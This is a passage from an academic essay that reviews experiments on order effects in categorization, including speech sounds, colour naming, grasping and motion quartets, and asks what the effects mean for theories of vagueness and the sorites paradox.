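The results of a hearing study are consistent with those from the quartets. In *Spatially dynamic binaural cues have a larger influence on auditory stream segregation*, Higgins, Secor and Ozmeral (2026) played a repeating low-high-low pattern that people hear either as one galloping rhythm or as two separate streams. A fixed difference in loudness or timing between the ears, which placed some of the notes off to one side, did not measurably change how often 15 listeners heard two streams. When the differences varied continuously, the perception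 of 31 listeners followed the change, with effects that the researchers describe as hysteresis-like. Slow button presses would also make switches look late in a continuously changing series, so the size of the lag matters as well as its direction.

Not all still pictures behave like the quartets. *Positive and negative hysteresis effects*, by Liaci, Fischer and colleagues, reports both late and early switching for ambiguous geometric figures and for the Mona Lisa's ambiguous expression.

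### One hand or two

People pick up a small box with one hand and a large one with both. The size at which they switch depends on their hand span and on whether the boxes have been growing or shrinking. Someone who shows hysteresis might keep using one hand until growing boxes reach 15 centimetres, but keep using both until shrinking boxes reach 13.

Lopresti-Goodman, Turvey and Frank published a model of late switching in 2011. *Negative hysteresis in the behavioral dynamics of the affordance graspable* (2013) identifies conditions under which people switch early instead. It explains early switching by adding a second, apparently inhibitory influence to the kind of model used for late switching.

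The grasping results are hard to explain if early switching depends only on words. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley suggested that people drop a colour description once it no longer strictly fits. Someone who reaches for a box with two hands isn't describing it, so something else must be able to cause an early switch. The results also make it unlikely that each kind of task has its own fixed direction, since both patterns appear when people choose between one hand and two.

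Grasping is an imperfect model of a sorites series for a different reason. Above some size, a person cannot hold the box in one hand, and that limit does not depend on anyone's judgment. The middle sizes, which she could pick up with one hand or two, are the closest thing to borderline cases, and order can affect her choice there without making her wrong.

### Conditions for late and early switching

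| Task | Switching | Passes through the row | Ends of the row in view | How people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say" and "stay", single run | Mostly late | One, out and back | No | Key after each sound |
| "Say" and "stay", all runs | Late and early equally often | Ten, out and back | No | Key after each sound |
| Vowels | 9 late, 4 early, 2 neither; no average shift | 100 in each direction | No | Key after each sound |
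| Motion quartets | Late | Many short trials | No | One report at the end of the trial |
| Grasping | Late in earlier work, early under some conditions in 2013 | Growing or shrinking series | No, but people have their own hand as a measure | One hand or two |
| Colour naming (2013) | Early, by half a step to one step | Many | No | A colour name, or yes or no to one |
| Colour matching (2013) | No shift found | Many | Yes | Choice between the two end colours |

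Repetition is the best-supported explanation, because Tuller's group found the difference with the same sounds and the same procedure. People who have gone along the row several times know that a change is coming and roughly where, much like the participants whom Kalmus warned. The colour namers of 2013, who judged hundreds of squares, also fit this account. The vowel listeners fit it badly, since after 100 passes in each direction more of them still switched late than early. It may matter that within a block they always moved in the same direction and jumped back to the start at the end of the row, whereas Tuller's listeners reversed direction.

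The boundary did not shift when people could see both ends of the series, but only the colour experiments show this, and in them the task changed along with the view. People switched early with the slow, hand-operated colour changes in Kalmus's study and late with the rapidly flashing quartets, but these studies differ in so many other ways that speed may have little to do with it. The quartet viewers answered only at the end, so a lag can occur without an answer at every step. None of the experiments compared spoken with silent answers, so we don't know whether saying "green" aloud commits a person more than pressing a key.

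What the middle cases are like may matter as much as any of these conditions. The evidence for late switching is strongest where people see one of two distinct things and nothing in between, as with the quartets. Early switching is best documented for colour names, where the middle shades look like neither colour or a bit of both. In a pilot with five people, Carter and colleagues found that order shifted judgements of ambiguous vowels more than judgements of the sharper contrast between "da" and "ga", but this leaves the direction of the shift open. A middle zone may encourage early switching, but this is a guess based on comparing results from different laboratories. Someone could test it by running the quartets and the path-length task on the same people and computing H for both.

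Comparisons between laboratories are not very reliable for now, partly because the rows have such different step sizes. In colour naming, the order effect covered 0.04 to 0.07 of the row. An effect of that size would be 0.8 to 1.3 steps on the 20-sound row from "say" to "stay", but only 0.2 to 0.4 of a step on the seven-vowel row. A group of 15 vowel listeners could therefore switch early by the same proportion as the colour namers without any visible shift in their average.

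The laboratories also measured the effect differently. Tuller's group classified each run by where the two switches fell, so a one-step difference in a single run counted as hysteresis. Carter and colleagues classified each person from hundreds of answers to two vowels. The colour researchers reported average boundaries for the group, which can hide a mixture of late and early switchers. Comparisons within one laboratory, such as first runs against later runs or colour naming against colour matching, are therefore better evidence about what makes people switch late or early than differences between fields.

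## Why does the boundary lag in some tasks and jump early in others?

Researchers have explained order effects by the stability of what people perceive, by comparison with earlier items, by habits of answering and by the way people choose words. Each explanation fits some experiments well and others poorly. The differences between the explanations are easiest to see on a single row of fifteen items with a random-order boundary at 8, as in the earlier examples.

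### Two stable states

Some sounds and pictures settle into one of two forms and tend to stay there. Tuller's group built its explanation of the "say" and "stay" results on this idea. Tuller compares perception to a sticky ball in a hilly landscape, where each valley is something the listener can hear. The ball's position is *x*, with "say" on the positive side and "stay" on the negative side, and the height of the ground is:

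$$V(x)=kx-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^4}{4}$$

The number *k* is the tilt of the landscape, and it rises with the length of the silent gap. When *k* is 0, the landscape has two equally deep valleys, at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, with a hill between them. A larger *k* raises the ground on the "say" side and lowers it on the "stay" side.

The ball can rest only where the ground is level, which means that the slope of *V* is zero:

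$$k-x+x^3=0,\quad\text{or}\quad k=x-x^3$$

For positive *x*, *x* − *x*³ has a maximum of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at *x* = 1/√3. Once *k* exceeds 0.385, no point on the "say" side is level, so the "say" valley disappears and the ball rolls into "stay". By symmetry, the "stay" valley exists only while *k* is above −0.385. Between −0.385 and 0.385 both valleys exist, and what the listener hears depends on where the ball already is.

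To apply the model to a row of fifteen items, let *k* = (*i* − 8)/7 for item *i*, so that *k* runs from −1 to +1. Going up, the ball starts in the "say" valley, which still exists at item 10 (*k* = 0.29) but is gone at item 11 (*k* = 0.43), so the switch comes at item 11. Going down, the "stay" valley still exists at item 6 but is gone at item 5, so the switch comes at item 5. H is therefore +6, three times the hysteresis in the first section's example.

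Real listeners switch sooner than this because fatigue, boredom and lapses of attention jolt the ball. In a rising series, the hill the ball must cross to leave its first valley is 0.25 high at item 8, 0.12 at item 9 and 0.03 at item 10. A jolt too weak to cause a switch at item 8 can therefore cause one at item 10. Tuller's group confirmed one prediction of this model when they found that listeners hearing a repeated sound were more likely to switch if it was near the transition than far from it.

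Jolts make H smaller, but they cannot make it negative. The ball always arrives from the "say" side on the way up and from the "stay" side on the way down, so at any given item it is at least as likely to be in the "say" valley on the way up as on the way down. If the jolts are strong enough to erase the effect of the starting point, the two probabilities become equal and H is zero. The model therefore predicts hysteresis or, at the extreme, a critical boundary, and any reliable case of enhanced contrast counts against it.

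The model does well when there are two distinct things to perceive. Raczaszek and colleagues tested it on the sentence "Pat or Kate and Bob will come", which can mean that Bob is definitely coming or that Pat may come alone. Speakers distinguish the two meanings by timing, mainly by lengthening a vowel and pausing where a phrase ends. The researchers recorded one speaker saying the sentence with each meaning, then changed the vowels and pauses of each recording in twelve steps until its timing matched the other's. Listeners heard the versions in order and then in reverse, and reported which meaning they understood. They tended to keep hearing the first meaning, as the model predicts.

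The researchers had also argued that either hysteresis or enhanced contrast would indicate two coexisting stable percepts. For hysteresis, the argument is sound only if habits of answering are not the cause. It is weak for enhanced contrast, because the invented colour judge who never reverses a stray answer also shows enhanced contrast, and she has no stable percepts.

### Adding practice to the model

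Tuller's group found early switching as often as late switching over the whole "say" and "stay" experiment, so they had to alter the model. They left the landscape alone and changed the way the tilt depends on the sounds:

$$k=k_0+\lambda+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\varepsilon\,\theta(n-n_c)(\lambda-\lambda_f)$$

Here λ is proportional to the gap, λ*f* is its value at the far end of the row, where the run turns round, and *k*₀ sets the starting point. The number ε stands for learning, experience of the language and attention. The function θ is 0 until the listener has heard a critical number of sounds, *n*c, and 1 after that. In Tuller's account, θ changes to 1 for the way back, when each step in the gap changes the tilt by 1 + ε times as much as before.

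Take a run that starts at item 1, goes to item 15 and returns, with λ scaled so that *k* rises by one seventh per item on the way out:

| ε | "Stay" first heard going out | "Say" first heard coming back | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Item 11 | Item 5 | +6 |
| 0.5 | Item 9 | Item 7 | +2 |
| 1.2 | Item 7 | Item 8 | −1 |

At item 8 the tilt is ε/2 on the way out and −ε/2 on the way back. If ε/2 is more than 0.385, the valley where the ball started has vanished by the middle of the row in both directions, so the listener switches early. Since ε grows with experience, people should show hysteresis (late switching) at first and enhanced contrast (early switching) later. This is consistent with Tuller's single-run experiment, in which late switching was by far the most common pattern.

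Besides where people switch, the altered model predicts how good an example of a word a sound will seem. With ε at 0.5, item 1 has a tilt of −0.75 at the start of the run and −1.75 when it returns at the end. The valley is then much steeper, so the same sound should seem a better example of "say" the second time. In 1995 Case, Tuller and two colleagues asked listeners to rate how good an example each sound was. The repeated sound got a better rating the second time in runs starting from either end, whereas selective adaptation would have suggested a worse one. The difference disappeared when they put randomly ordered sounds between the first and last.

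This is good evidence that orderly change affects perception of speech sounds. It is weaker evidence for the explanation of early switching, because the researchers added ε to produce that pattern, and a suitable ε can produce any H in the table. Carter's vowel listeners are also a problem for the explanation, since after long practice more of them switched late than early. *Negative hysteresis in the behavioral dynamics of the affordance graspable* similarly adds an inhibitory influence to account for early switching in grasping.

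The two-valley model naturally describes the motion quartets, which have no middle cases, but it fits colours badly even apart from the question of direction. A bluish green looks intermediate, and a person may hesitate over its name without her perception flipping between a clear blue and a clear green.

### Comparison with other items

People tend to exaggerate the difference between two things when they judge one beside the other. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2005) measured this tendency in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*, using patches that ranged from blue to purple. They first showed each participant single patches to find the one they called blue about half the time. They then showed that borderline patch and its neighbours in side-by-side pairs, and asked whether the left patch, the right patch, both or neither was blue.

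In the experiment with these four answers, sixteen people called the borderline patch blue 60 per cent of the time when its companion was an identical patch. The figure was 72 per cent beside the purplest patch, three steps away, and 45 per cent beside the bluest. Companions one step away made little difference, giving 63 and 56 per cent. The contrast grew with distance but levelled off after two steps.

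A strong colour can also change how the eye responds to a nearby patch, so Hampton and colleagues ran a check without colour words. People watched one patch for a slight change while another patch changed from blue to purple or back. When the changing patch surrounded the watched one, people noticed 78 per cent of changes in the opposite direction and 45 per cent of those in the same direction. When the patches were apart, as in the main experiments, they noticed 72 per cent of both. The researchers concede that this does not rule out every effect in the eye. They also found contrast in 21 of 23 people using pictures that changed from a cat into a dog, where colour vision does not matter.

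Tolerance would also lead us to expect assimilation between nearly identical patches. In a model by the psychologists Neil Stewart and Gordon Brown, a very similar item pulls a judgment towards its own category and a very different one pushes it away. But Hampton and colleagues found significant assimilation in only one of their experiments, and they report that Stewart and Brown had trouble finding it too.

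They suggest that a need for consistency hides the companion patch's effect. In 2,688 trials of the four-answer experiment, people called the bluer patch purple and the purpler one blue only four times. So when someone judges the slightly bluer companion purple, she has to call the borderline patch purple as well, even in some cases where the companion would otherwise have pulled it towards blue.

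In a sorites series the previous item is always one step away, and Hampton and colleagues found almost no effect at that distance. Comparison can therefore shift the boundary noticeably only if people also compare the new item with items further back. Showing items in a series rather than in pairs probably does not weaken the effect, though. Hampton and colleagues cite a study in which a face seemed more attractive after an unattractive face but less attractive beside one, so contrast seems to occur more easily when people see things one after another.

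### From pairs to a series

Hampton and colleagues show that a simple rule fits their colour data well. A person has a dividing line between blue and purple, and the line moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the average of the patches in view. If a patch is at *T* and its companion is at *X*, both measured from the original line, the patch's distance from the shifted line is *T*(1 − *a*/2) − *aX*/2. Moving a patch by one step changed people's answers about nine times as much as moving its companion by one step, and a nine-to-one ratio between the two coefficients gives *a* = 0.2.

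The same rule can be carried over to a series, on the assumption that the average covers the last *m* patches, including the current one. On the way up, that average is *i* − (*m* − 1)/2, which is always lower than the current patch. The person switches at the patch that coincides with the line:

$$i=8+0.2\left(i-\frac{m-1}{2}-8\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad i=8-\frac{m-1}{8}$$

In falling order the boundary shifts by the same amount in the other direction, so H is −(*m* − 1)/4. A memory of two patches gives −0.25, four patches −0.75 and five patches −1. The colour-naming experiments of 2013 gave about −0.6 and −1.0, so a person who remembers three to five patches would behave much like those participants. The match is only suggestive, because the length of the memory is a free choice and the one-fifth figure comes from pairs seen side by side.

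A rule that the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in the 1960s gives the same direction. On his range-frequency theory, a person judges an item partly by its place between the lowest and highest items she has in mind, and partly by its rank among them:

$$J=wR+(1-w)F,\qquad R=\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{rank}-1}{N-1}$$

*S* is the item's position, *N* is the number of items, and *w* is the weight on the range. Suppose a person has seen patches 1 to 5 in ascending order. Patch 5 is the highest so far, so R = (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1. It also ranks fifth of five, so F = 1, and J = 1 whatever *w* is. The same holds for every later patch, since each is the highest seen so far. In a descending series the newest patch is always the lowest, so J = 0. Each new patch therefore seems as green as possible on the way up and as blue as possible on the way down, which favours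 an early switch in both directions.

Taken literally, this is much too strong, because the person would call patch 2 green although it is a clear blue. People already know what clear greens look like before the experiment begins, so a more sensible version takes the whole row as the range and lets only the rank depend on the patches seen so far. On the way up, J is then *w*(*i* − 1)/14 + (1 − *w*). If she says "green" once J passes one half, and *w* is 0.95, she switches at 7.6 going up and 8.4 going down, so H is −0.7. With equal weights, which researchers often use when they apply the rule to ratings, she would still switch almost at once. Range-frequency theory explains the direction of the colour result, but it fits the size only if rank has very little weight.

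Both rules have trouble explaining the effect of practice. Someone going through a row for the first time has seen only one end of it, so comparing each item with the last few should make her switch earliest on the first run. After many runs she knows the whole row and has less reason to make that comparison. Tuller's group found the opposite pattern, in which people switched late on first runs and more often switched early on later ones.

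Tuller's repetition test does not refute adaptation-level theory, although she also takes it as evidence against the theory. In this older idea of Harry Helson's, people judge each stimulus against a running average. The first six sounds average 3.5 in the gradual run and 1.8 in the run that repeats sound 1 five times. If the dividing line followed the average, it would be lower after the repetitions and listeners would switch earlier, which is what she found. The late switching in single runs is the stronger objection to the theory.

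### Habits of answering

An ascending or descending run is also the oldest way of measuring a sensory threshold. In the method of limits, an experimenter starts with a sound too faint to hear and raises it step by step until the person hears it, then lowers a loud one until she no longer hears it. Psychologists have long warned of two errors in this method. In the error of habituation, the person keeps giving the same answer after her perception has changed. In the error of anticipation, she expects a change and reports it before it happens.

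The invented participant with the logistic curve has a boundary of 8 and an *s* of 1. To model habituation, suppose that at each patch she has a 50% chance of repeating her last answer and otherwise judges the patch afresh. Her boundary moves to about 8.8 going up and 7.2 going down, and H is about +1.7. To model anticipation, suppose that at each patch she has a 50% chance of answering as if the next patch had already arrived. Her boundary is then 7.5 going up and 8.5 going down, and H is −1.

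In each case the two boundaries still average 8, which is why experimenters who want a threshold run the series in both directions and take the mean. The mean removes the errors only if they are equally strong in both directions. It can't be used to find H, because H consists of what differs between the two directions.

Whether people make errors of habituation or anticipation may depend on whether they know the direction of the series. Someone who does not know it cannot anticipate the change, so she can only make the error of habituation. Once she knows that blue will turn into green, she can look out for the first sign of green. This fits the early switching of Kalmus's forewarned participants and of Tuller's listeners after their first run. It also fits the behaviour of Raffman's participants, who kept their new answer when the series turned back without warning.

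Habits of answering can therefore explain why the boundary lags or jumps early, and why practice has an effect, without any change in how things look or sound. But some experiments count against part of this explanation. Hock's quartet viewers still switched late when they gave only one report per trial, and Tuller's repetition test gives less clear evidence against a habit of pressing the same key. The ratings that Case and colleagues collected are also hard to explain this way, because a habit of answering "say" would give listeners no reason to rate the last "say" above the first.

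Anticipation does not easily explain the results of the vowel experiments. Carter's listeners answered faster in ordered runs, which suggests that they knew what was coming, but their average boundary did not move. Either they used this knowledge to prepare a response without changing their answer, or anticipation and habituation roughly cancelled across the group. The second possibility would fit the mixture of late and early switchers, but nobody has measured anticipation and habituation errors separately in the same people.

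### Choosing a word that fits

Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley explain the early switch in colour naming by a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and they assume that speakers rank accuracy first.

Suppose patches 1 to 6 in a row are clearly yellow, 7 to 9 are a mixture, and 10 to 15 are clearly orange. A person starting from the yellow end says "yellow" up to patch 6, since the word is accurate and informative. At patch 7 "yellow" would still be informative, since the patch has a good deal of yellow in it, but it is no longer strictly accurate, so she switches to "orange", the only other name allowed. A person starting from the orange end says "orange" down to patch 10 and switches to "yellow" at patch 9 for the same reason.

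| Region | Patches | Coming from yellow | Coming from orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1 to 6 | "Yellow" | "Yellow" |
| Mixed | 7 to 9 | "Orange" | "Yellow" |
| Orange | 10 to 15 | "Orange" | "Orange" |

The person switches names at patch 7 going up and at patch 9 going down, so H = −2. Her answers in the two directions differ only in the mixed region, where she always uses the name of the colour she is moving towards. The measured shifts were a third to a half as large as this. The mixed region may have been narrower than three patches, or people may have followed the rule only some of the time.

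The obvious objection is that "orange" does not strictly fit patch 7 either. If accuracy rules out "yellow", it should rule out "orange" as well, and then it gives no reason to switch. The account works better when people agree or disagree with a single word. Someone coming from yellow agrees with "yellow" until it stops being strictly true, and her "disagree" at patch 7 means only that the patch is not a proper yellow. Someone coming from orange has been disagreeing because the patches were not yellow in any sense. At patch 9 some yellow has appeared, so a flat denial stops being accurate and she agrees. With two colour names, one has to suppose that "orange" at patch 7 serves as a way of saying "no longer yellow". (The idea that a word has a strict sense and a looser one belongs to a theory of vagueness that these researchers defend.)

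A simpler idea about word choice is that people give different names to things that look different, just to mark the difference. Hampton and colleagues tested this by pairing a patch on the border of blue and purple with reddish purples. If people only wanted distinct names, they should have called the borderline patch purple less often as its companion became a purer purple, but the companion's exact colour made no reliable difference. Any reddish companion did make people somewhat less likely to call the patch purple, and the researchers could only guess that this was because their screen showed blues and reds with different clarity. The test does not directly address the proposal of Égré and his colleagues, which concerns whether the old word fits and does not involve a companion.

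Raffman's data are stronger evidence against the forced-choice explanation. If the order effect arose because people in the mixed region had to choose between two ill-fitting names, it should disappear when they have a third answer. Raffman's participants could answer "?", but Égré still found order effects in her data.

The reversals in Raffman's experiment are a further difficulty. Suppose a person switches from "blue" to "green" at patch 7 because it is the first patch that isn't strictly blue. When the computer takes her back to patch 6, "blue" strictly applies again, so if she is trying to be accurate, she should say "blue" at once. Raffman's participants instead called such patches green. Early switching in grasping remains a third difficulty.

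### What visible end points leave standing

The early switch found in 2013 disappeared in the matching task, where both end colours stayed in view. Habits of answering don't easily explain this, because participants could anticipate a change, or keep pressing the same key, just as easily when matching as when naming. The only exception is refusing to go back on a stray answer, which fits the result because precise matching leaves few stray answers.

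The altered two-state model has the same problem. In this model, people switch early because of their experience of the row, but participants had equal experience of the row in both tasks. The model could explain the difference only if visible end colours left people with a single stable percept for each patch, and nothing in the model implies that they would.

The comparison account easily fits the matching result. Someone who can see both end colours has a blue and a green in front of her whatever patches came before, and their average is the middle of the row. For the person with a memory of four patches, H was −0.75. If both end colours enter her average again each time she looks at a patch, they make up two thirds of it, and H shrinks to about −0.2. The matching task was too small to detect such a shift reliably, so earlier patches may still have had some influence. On Parducci's rule,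 visible ends fix the range but don't change the ranks, so the rule fits the result only if rank has the small weight that the naming data already required.

The preference for accurate words also survives, for a different reason. The question of which end colour a patch is closer to has a definite answer almost everywhere in the row, and nobody has to decide whether "yellow" strictly fits.

A naming task with both end colours in view would separate the two explanations. If comparison causes the early switch, the switch should nearly vanish, as it did in matching. If people switch because the old word no longer fits, the early switch should remain, since a clear yellow beside patch 7 doesn't make that patch a better example of yellow. Matching from memory, with the end colours hidden, would also test this, because the early switch should return only if comparison causes it.

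None of this applies to the late switching in motion quartets, ambiguous sentences and first runs of sounds, where nobody has tried showing people both ends of the series. Two stable states are still the best explanation for those cases. Raffman's reversals may have the same explanation, or they may come from habits of answering, because her participants did not know that the series had changed direction.

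## What do order effects show about borderline cases?

A participant in Raffman's experiment calls patch 6 blue and patch 7 green. When the computer takes her back to patch 6, she calls it green. Raffman remarks in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* that even epistemicists accept that we use vague words competently, so we can't say that she doesn't know what "blue" means. Theorists of vagueness disagree about whether both of her answers can be true. Some of their theories also imply something about where she ought to switch, and the experiments can test that implication.

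### Answers that change the context

Contextualists hold that both answers can be true, because what "blue" covers changed in between. The idea goes back to *The Paradox of the Heap* (Kamp 1981), which treats a context as the set of sentences a speaker has accepted so far. Starting from the green end of the row, we reach the premise "if patch 12 is green, then patch 11 is green". To evaluate it, we first add "patch 12 is green" to the context and then ask about patch 11. Patch 11 barely differs from patch 12, which we have already accepted as green, so it is green too. Every premise of this kind is true in its own context.

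According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamp uses another test for the general premise, which covers all the steps at once. He counts it as true only if the context stays coherent after we add it. With a clear green at one end of the row and a clear blue at the other, adding it would make the same sentence both true and false. So on his account the general premise is false although all its instances are true, which is an odd result for the word "every".

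On this account, each accepted answer makes the next similar answer easier to accept, so we would expect a late switch, as Nicholas Smith predicted for his walk along a series.

In *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, Baumgaertner models a similar idea with a simple program. It stores 40, 47 and 50 as examples of "middle-aged" and accepts any age up to five years beyond the lowest or highest example, so it accepts ages 35 to 55. If the program does not store the cases it classifies, it will always accept 55 and reject 56. If it adds each accepted case to its examples, accepting 55 extends the range to 60, so it then accepts 56. Someone who tests this second version with neighbouring ages in rising order will not find the edge at 55, even though the category has an exact edge at every moment. Baumgaertner concludes that our failure to find sharp boundaries does not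 show that there are none.

Given cases in rising order, this toy program would accept 60, then 65, and so on, until cases began to fall under a competing category such as "elderly". Because the category expands with each case it accepts, the program would show hysteresis on the outward run. The colour namers in the 2013 study switched early, which counts against such accounts.

It is not evidence against Raffman's version of contextualism. *Vagueness without paradox* (Raffman 1994) discusses fifty patches that run from red to orange, each just noticeably different from the next. Neighbours look alike when judged as a pair, but may look different when judged one at a time. A person who goes along our blue–green row in pairs may call patch 7 blue when she sees it with patch 6, and green when she sees it with patch 8. Her judgment of a patch can change from one pair to the next, but she never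 calls two patches in the same pair different colours. Raffman thinks we accept the paradox's general premise partly because we confuse it with this true claim about pairs.

Raffman hypothesizes that when patches come one at a time, a speaker who switches from one colour word to another also changes her dispositions towards patches she has already judged. She calls this backward spread. On this hypothesis, a participant who calls patches 5 and 6 blue and then calls patch 7 green becomes disposed to call 5 and 6 green too. Before the switch she was disposed to call neither 6 nor 7 green, and afterwards she is disposed to call both green, so her dispositions never put a line between them. The line is now between patches 4 and 5, which she is not judging at that moment.

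Backward spread implies nothing about where the switch comes on the way out, so neither an early nor a late switch counts against it. The relevant evidence is the flip after a reversal. Chance alone produces some flips, and a participant could also flip because she keeps pressing the same key. An experimenter could separate backward spread from repeated key presses by changing the question from "Is this green?" to "Is this blue?" at the moment of reversal. A participant who has just said "yes" to patch 7 should then say "no" to patch 6 if "green" has spread backward, and "yes" if she is repeating herself.

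Contextualism also faces a linguistic objection. Some contextualists, such as Scott Soames, hold that vague words work like "now", whose reference depends on the occasion. Jason Stanley points out that in "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", the unspoken "now" must pick out the same time for Jill as for Jack. What "heap" applies to should therefore not be able to shift along a chain such as "if that is a heap, then that is too, and if that is, then that is", yet the chain is still paradoxical. Raffman replies that vague words behave like "big" in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard does vary. But elephants and fleas are different kinds of thing, unlike two neighbouring heaps. If the standard shifts between the heaps, the act of judging must have shifted it, and only experiments can show whether it does.

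### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists such as Williamson hold that patch 6 is either blue or not blue, and that judging it doesn't change which. If nothing is both blue and green, at least one of the participant's answers was false. Williamson holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, through a function too complicated for anyone to know. Order effects make that function more complicated, because people use "green" differently depending on the direction of the series, and the function has to take both uses into account.

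Critics ask how use could settle a case in which people lean equally towards a word and its denial. Williamson answers that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, so where use is evenly balanced, the word does not apply. At the exact middle of our row, that would make both "green" and "blue" false. The participant, a competent speaker who looked carefully, would then be mistaken in both of her answers, which is strange but not contradictory.

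Epistemicists can also explain early switching. According to Williamson's margin-for-error principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, we can know that a patch is green only if patches that differ very slightly from it are green too. Suppose patch 9 is the first green patch and the margin is one step. Nobody can know that patch 9 is green, because patch 8 is not. People can know that patches 10 and above are green, and that patches 7 and below are not.

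A careful speaker drops an answer as soon as she can no longer know that it is true, so she gives up "not green" at patch 8 on the way up and "green" at patch 9 on the way down. Her H is −1. A stubborn speaker keeps an answer until she knows that it is false, so she switches at patch 10 going up and at patch 7 going down. Her H is +3. The idea that people switch when they become unsure therefore fits enhanced contrast and hysteresis equally well, depending on whether people drop or keep an answer they are unsure of. The careful speaker's H matches the colour experiment with a single word, but it would be −3 with a margin of two steps, so the size of the shift is no evidence for the theory.

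Delia Graff Fara defended a variant on which the line is sharp and unknowable but moves with the speaker's interests. People have a standing interest in efficiency, and telling two very similar things apart takes effort, especially while they are considering both. They therefore treat the two as the same for present purposes, so the line never falls between them while they are being compared. On this variant, the participant's two answers about patch 6 can both be true.

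### Neither blue nor green

Some philosophers think that sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. On their view, the participant said something untrue both times and should have answered "?". A forced choice between two untrue answers cannot fully explain the order effect, because Raffman's participants could answer "?" and order still changed where some of them began giving that answer.

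This result gives some empirical support to an old objection to theories that divide the row into true, false and in-between cases. The in-between category was meant to avoid a sharp line, but it requires two. If order moves the edge of the "?" region just as it moves the edge of "blue", the first edge seems as vague as the second.

Supervaluationists add that there are many acceptable ways of making "green" precise, and that a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. They could say that order affects which of these ways a person has in mind. Each way makes every patch either green or not green, so "green and not green" is false of every patch in the row, including the middle ones. Participants in the 2013 colour experiments did not treat it as false of every patch.

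### "Blue and not blue"

The second of those experiments also asked people whether they agreed with descriptions such as "blue and green" and "blue and not blue". In the middle of the row, people agreed with these more than with the single descriptions, by an average of 12 per cent in one set of colours and 21 per cent in the other.

This is hard to explain if people are estimating which side of a hidden line a patch is on, because two things can never be more probable together than either is alone. It is also hard to explain on the usual kind of degree theory, where a conjunction is only as true as its less true part. If a patch is green to degree *v*, then "green and not green" is true to degree min(*v*, 1 − *v*), which never exceeds one half.

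In 2012 Pablo Cobreros, Égré, Ripley and Robert van Rooij published a theory that does better. They start from an ordinary sharp division of the row and define two further ways of applying a word. A patch is tolerantly green if at least one patch very similar to it is green, and strictly green if every patch very similar to it is green. (Each patch counts as similar to itself.) With the line between patches 8 and 9, and "very similar" meaning at most one step apart, the row divides like this:

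| Patches | "Green" | "Not green" | "Green and not green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Not even tolerantly true | Strictly true | Not even tolerantly true |
| 8 and 9 | Tolerantly true | Tolerantly true | Tolerantly true |
| 10 to 15 | Strictly true | Not even tolerantly true | Not even tolerantly true |

The paradox then fails because its steps, though each valid, cannot be chained together. Cobreros and his colleagues call an inference valid if strictly true premises always lead to a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. Patch 10 is strictly green, so we may infer that patch 9 is green, which is tolerantly true. But to infer in the same way that patch 8 is green, we would need "patch 9 is green" to be strictly true, and it isn't.

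To explain why people agree with contradictions, they add that people read a sentence strictly if it could be strictly true of something, and tolerantly otherwise. "Green" can be strictly true, so people read it strictly and often reject it for patch 8. "Green and not green" cannot be strictly true of anything, so people read it tolerantly and accept it, which is how they can accept a conjunction more often than its parts.

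This account fits the conjunction results best among the theories here, but the fit is less impressive than a successful prediction would be, because psychologists and philosophers had already found that people accept such sentences about borderline cases, and two of the four theorists helped run the colour experiment. A believer in a sharp line can also reply that "blue and not blue" is a loose way of saying "bluish" or "hard to call". The order effects on these sentences were fragile, so we do not know whether the region where people accept them moves with the direction of the series.

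Order effects on single words cannot distinguish this theory from epistemicism. A patch is strictly green if every very similar patch is green, and by the margin-for-error principle, a speaker can know that a patch is green only if the same condition holds. So a speaker who insists on strict truth and a speaker who insists on knowledge switch answers at the same patches.

### Why an early switch is compatible with overlap

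If categories overlap, so that some middle patches are both yellow and orange, one might expect people who start at the yellow end to switch late, because "yellow" still applies throughout the overlap. Early switching would then suggest that there is no overlap, and perhaps that there is a gap between the categories.

The inference fails because a person can use either word where the two overlap. Suppose patches 7 to 9 are both yellow and orange. Someone who uses the new word as soon as it applies switches at patch 7 going up and at patch 9 going down, so H is −2. Someone who keeps the old word as long as it applies switches at patch 10 going up and at patch 6 going down, so H is +4.

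Now suppose that patches 7 to 9 are neither yellow nor orange. A person who drops the old word as soon as it fails switches at 7 in rising order and 9 in falling order. One who waits until the new word applies switches at 10 and 6. These are the same numbers as before. The direction of the switch depends on how people choose between words, and the same choices produce the same H whether the middle of the row is an overlap or a gap. Asking people directly about "both" and "neither" is a better way to tell an overlap from a gap, so the conjunction results matter more for this question than the boundaries do.

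### Does any of this touch the paradox?

Critics of Raffman's 1994 account object that it deals only with the forced march. The sorites paradox is about grains, heights or ages, and it would be just as troubling if nobody ever judged the cases one by one. A psychological account may explain why the general premise seems true to someone on the march, but it does not explain what is wrong with the premise.

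The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a row counts as a sorites series only if neighbours differ by a marginal amount, and that what counts as marginal is a matter of psychology, or at least of intuition. This is right, but it shows only that psychology helps to settle which rows are sorites series. It doesn't show whether the order in which someone inspects piles affects which of them are heaps.

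Raffman's later theory, in *Unruly Words*, is less exposed to the objection. On this theory a vague word has several equally acceptable stopping places, even within one context. For example, a speaker judging ballerinas in 2024, from age 60 down to 20, may stop applying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5. Each stopping place gives the word a range, and "32 is old" is true relative to some ranges and false relative to others. Every range has a last age, so the general premise of the paradox is false relative to each range. This solution requires neither a forced march nor a shift in context. The participant who called patch 6 blue and then green used two acceptable ranges one after the other.

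On Raffman's view, order effects still explain how a speaker manages to stop. Her stopping place is arbitrary, so someone who stopped elsewhere would not be making a mistake, as they would if it were a boundary. But if she called patch 6 blue and patch 7 green, and stood by both, she would still be treating two nearly identical patches differently without being able to justify it. She avoids this because the switch to green spreads backward to patch 6.

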